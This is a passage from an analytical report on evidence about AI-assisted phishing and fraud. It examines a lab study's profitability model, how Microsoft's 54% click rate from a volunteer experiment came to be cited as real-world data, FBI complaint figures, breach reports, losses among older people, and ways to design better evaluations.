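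The AI's emails and the human expert's had almost the same click rate in the experiment, so in the model the average loss per email is about $1.70 for both. But the expert spent 30 minutes on each email, while the AI needed one minute of human time. In 500 hours, the expert could send 1,000 emails and take about $1,700, while someone using the AI could send 30,000 and take about $52,000. Victims would lose about 30 times as much, even though the AI's emails were no more persuasive.

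The paper's best-known economic claim is that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. That factor depends heavily on the assumptions, because the human expert's profit is close to zero. With the global average wage of $2.25 an hour and the middle value of q, the AI user makes $98.00 an hour and the expert $1.20, a factor of about 80. With the high value of q, the factor is 36. With US wages and the middle value, the expert would earn $31 an hour more in an ordinary job, so the comparison gives no meaningful factor.

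The model also leaves out the work of turning a click into money, so Heiding and colleagues think it probably overestimates profits. The omission also exaggerates AI's advantage over human experts. If each successful attack takes two hours of work after the click, such as emptying an account and moving the money, that adds about a minute and a half to the average time per email. The AI user then needs 2.5 minutes per email and the expert 31.5, so the AI's speed advantage falls from a factor of 30 to about 12.

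Finally, the researchers estimated that building the system would take 260 hours of work, worth $16,120. A criminal paid at the global average would have to target about 9,900 people to recover this cost with the middle value of q, or about 46,000 with the low value. This favours large groups, or services such as Tycoon2FA that can spread the cost over many customers.

### How 54% became a statistic about real attacks

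Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* gave a click rate of 54% for phishing emails automated with AI and 12% for ordinary ones (Microsoft, 2025). It added that AI could raise profits by up to 50 times, citing the 2024 preprint of the experiment on 101 volunteers by Heiding and colleagues. The citation is attached to the claim about profits, but the click rates almost certainly come from the experiment too, because both match its results exactly and appear in the same paragraph.

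The 54% therefore comes from 26 volunteers who had agreed to receive marketing emails, not from the victims of real criminals.

Later versions left out this background. Microsoft's infographic *AI's double-edged influence* (2025) repeats both click rates, and its only endnote attributes all data, unless otherwise stated, to the company's own incident-response team. In its 2026 post about Tycoon2FA, Microsoft wrote "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%" when criminals use AI, but cited no study. Microsoft also called the change a 450% increase, but a rise from 12% to 54% is a 350% increase, because 54% is 4.5 times 12%.

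Journalists understandably took the numbers as observations of real attacks. PC Gamer ran the headline *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* and told readers that most of the report's data came from Microsoft's 2025 financial year. SC Media made the same claim in *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, citing another news site. Elsewhere, Microsoft's summary of its report called AI-driven phishing "three times more effective" than traditional campaigns, which doesn't match either click rate.

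Microsoft would need unusual data to observe a figure like 54% directly. It would have to know which criminal emails AI had written, how many people received each one and how many clicked. An AI developer who cites the 54% as evidence of harm outside the laboratory would be using a laboratory-style result as both the test and its confirmation.

### What people report to the FBI

The best-known US record of online fraud comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, and losses rose 26% from the year before to $20.877 billion, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. The table combines the complaint counts from IC3's annual report (2026) with a list of the ten costliest crime types from an IC3 brochure.

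| Type of complaint | Complaints | Reported loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | Under $282 million | Under $1,500 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,000 |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | $44,000 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3 billion | $121,000 |
| Anything that mentions AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $40,000 |
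| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $21,000 |

Phishing is the most common type of complaint but isn't among the ten costliest, so its losses must be below the $282 million lost to the tenth. Business email compromise, in which criminals use or imitate a work account to redirect payments, drew about an eighth as many complaints and cost at least ten times as much. Microsoft explains that criminals often begin a business email compromise by phishing for a password. If the victim then reports the stolen payment, the loss counts as business email compromise rather than phishing.

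This was IC3's first report with a separate section on AI. Complaints that mentioned AI made up 2.2% of the total and 4.3% of the losses, so their average loss was about twice the overall average. That doesn't show that AI makes a fraud more costly. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of the AI losses came from investment fraud, which is expensive with or without AI.

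The FBI warned that the AI count may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". Victims usually can't tell whether a model wrote the messages they received, so the count probably misses many cases. But it may also include fraud that didn't use AI, so it isn't strictly a floor. A victim might mention AI because the fraudster advertised an AI trading program that never existed. Others may mistake a human fraudster for a machine, as people in the voice-phishing survey often did with human callers.

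Even a perfect count of losses involving AI would not measure the harm that AI adds. If a criminal gang replaces its human writers with a model and defrauds the same people of the same amount, every loss involves AI, but the victims are no worse off than before. So complaints can't show whether a model has caused the additional harm that Google's manipulation threshold requires.

Complaints also leave out people who never report a fraud, and AARP, an organisation for older Americans, says this is common. Some victims don't yet know they have been defrauded. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI looks for people who are still paying into fake cryptocurrency investments and warns them. It had notified more than 8,000 people and prevented over $500 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is roughly $60,000 in prevented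 losses per person notified, and these people might otherwise not have complained for months.

### Breaches, blocked emails and banned accounts

For its 2026 report on how criminals get into organisations, the telecoms company Verizon analysed more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches in 145 countries. Criminals began 31% of breaches by exploiting a software flaw, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Software flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Stolen passwords accounted for 13%, and people contributed to 62% of breaches, as eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports. A person can contribute by making a mistake without anyone deceiving them, so the 62% is not a measure of persuasion.

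These shares are easy to misread. If breaches that start with phishing rise from 1,000 to 1,200 while all breaches rise from 5,000 to 8,000, phishing's share falls from 20% to 15% even though phishing does more damage. The headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) links AI to the whole 31%, but Verizon said only that criminals use AI to exploit known flaws faster. Verizon's study also leaves out private individuals, such as a pensioner who sends savings to a fraudster.

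The reported proportion of attacks that start with phishing depends on the source of the data. In one report, Microsoft says that phishing was the starting point for 6% of the cases its incident-response team investigated and 35% of the attacks its monitoring service flagged. Incident responders probably see more of the serious cases that an organisation couldn't handle alone, while a monitoring service sees attacks at an earlier stage.

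Other records count attempts. KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails from April to June 2026. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a sharp rise at the end of September. These counts include only emails that Microsoft recognised, so they miss some of those most likely to fool people. Dividing the number of FBI complaints by the number of Microsoft's emails would not give a success rate, because the two cover different countries and victims.

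Evidence about criminals' use of AI still comes mostly from individual cases. In a summary of its 2026 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) describes an espionage campaign in late 2025, reported by Anthropic, that AI helped to coordinate. The first documented case of automated ransomware extortion followed in July 2026. Microsoft had seen similar intrusions, but their number remained low, and people still directed most complex attacks. The intruders got in through exposed services with known software flaws and didn't have to persuade anyone, so the most autonomous AI attacks on record are weak evidence about persuasion.

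Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports about people who misused their models. These reports can show that criminals use a model to write scam messages. A developer can see the account and its requests, but usually not the victims, the payments or the messages that failed. It also can't see criminals who run an open model on their own computers.

### When a few people bear most of the loss

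The last term in the chain, the loss per case, varies far more than any click rate. Heiding and colleagues assumed a loss of $136 for a successful phishing attack, while the average loss reported in complaints about business email compromise is $121,000. IBM's 2026 study of 602 organisations found that a data breach cost about $6 million on average, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. That figure is the organisation's cost, not the criminal's takings, and it covers only breaches of between 2,590 and 115,380 records. The largest of these figures is about 44,000 times the smallest, a much wider gap than that between click rates of 12% and 54%. Harm therefore depends heavily on whom the criminal reaches and what they can lose.

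Reported losses are concentrated among older people. People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all IC3 complaints in 2025 and reported $7.7 billion, or 37% of the losses. The difference is larger for complaints that mention AI. PPC Land reports that older people filed 3,143 of them and lost $352 million, an average of $112,000, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else. Older people may have more savings to take, so the gap doesn't show that they are easier to deceive. A few very large losses could also account for much of the $112,000 average.

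A test on typical participants can miss this kind of harm almost completely. Suppose criminals contact a million people, of whom 1,000 are at high risk because they are isolated and have large savings. The criminals then switch to a new model:

| | Ordinary people (999,000) | People at high risk (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per victim | $200 | $150,000 |
| Share who comply, old model | 2.0% | 5% |
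| Share who comply, new model | 2.2% | 30% |
| Total loss, old model | $4.0 million | $7.5 million |
| Total loss, new model | $4.4 million | $45 million |

The overall success rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, a difference that would not be statistically significant in most studies, but total losses more than quadruple, from $11.5 million to $49.4 million. A study with 2,000 randomly chosen participants would include about two people at high risk on average, with a 14% chance of including none.

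Recruiting such people deliberately would require far fewer participants than random sampling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 30%, an evaluator would need about 35 of them per model. A random sample would need about 35,000 people per model to include that many. The tasks would have to be harmless, and the evaluator would have to guess in advance which traits put someone at risk. Banks and fraud investigators could help with that guess, since they know who has lost large sums.

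A small study can't rule out rare outcomes either. If none of 3,000 participants does something dangerous, such as agreeing to move all their savings, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would be 10,000 people among 10 million users.

### Why tests find large effects and harm records find little

In experiments, AI models have changed investment choices, raised donations and matched skilled phishing writers. Yet complaints that mention AI account for about a twentieth of the losses reported to the FBI. One explanation is that the experiments exaggerate the harm, because researchers deliver the message, pay people to read it and stop before a bank or a colleague can intervene. Criminals' income may also be limited by how much money they can launder rather than by how persuasive they are. They need accounts to receive stolen money and people to move it, and Microsoft describes regional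 hubs for recruiting such people. If a gang can launder only $1 million a month, it won't earn much more by using a more persuasive model.

The other explanation is that the harm is real but hidden or reported late. A victim who can't recognise AI can't report that it was used, and a romance-investment scam can run for months before the victim suspects anything. The FBI's latest full year of data is 2025, so its figures also exclude losses from 2026, when models were much more capable.

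The complaint data put a rough limit on how much AI raised total losses. Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025, and the losses that mention AI equal about a fifth of that increase. Even if AI caused the entire increase, it didn't multiply total reported losses several times over that year, although AI phishing has been reported to be 4.5 times as effective. This limit assumes that the share of victims who report stayed about the same. It also applies only to the total, since losses among isolated older people could have doubled without changing it much.

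Both explanations are probably partly right. The tests overstate the harm per person contacted because they leave out most of the steps that lead to it, and the complaints understate how much fraud involves AI. An evaluator can't work out the size of one error from the size of the other.

Investigators sometimes seize a scam operation's computers, which may hold every message it sent and every payment it received. They could use these records to compare success per contact before and after the operation adopted AI. If the rate stayed flat, that would suggest that the tests exaggerate how much AI helps scammers persuade people, unless the operation had also begun to contact less promising targets. Investigators should also count contacts per worker, because AI could increase losses just by letting each worker contact more people.

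Researchers could also examine the saved messages of a random sample of fraud victims for signs of AI, instead of relying on what victims noticed. Including messages from before 2020 would show how often the method mistakes human writing for AI. If 40% of recent cases involved AI, the FBI's 2.2% would greatly understate its use. Annual surveys of the general population would help with under-reporting, particularly if they asked when contact began and when the person realised it was fraud.

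Comparing languages might separate the effect of AI from other trends. Criminals who couldn't write good Finnish or Hungarian had little chance of sustaining a long conversation with someone who spoke nothing else, and language models remove that obstacle. If AI is adding much harm, losses from written scams should have grown faster in those languages than in English since good models became available. Similar growth across languages would point to other causes, such as easier payments in cryptocurrency.
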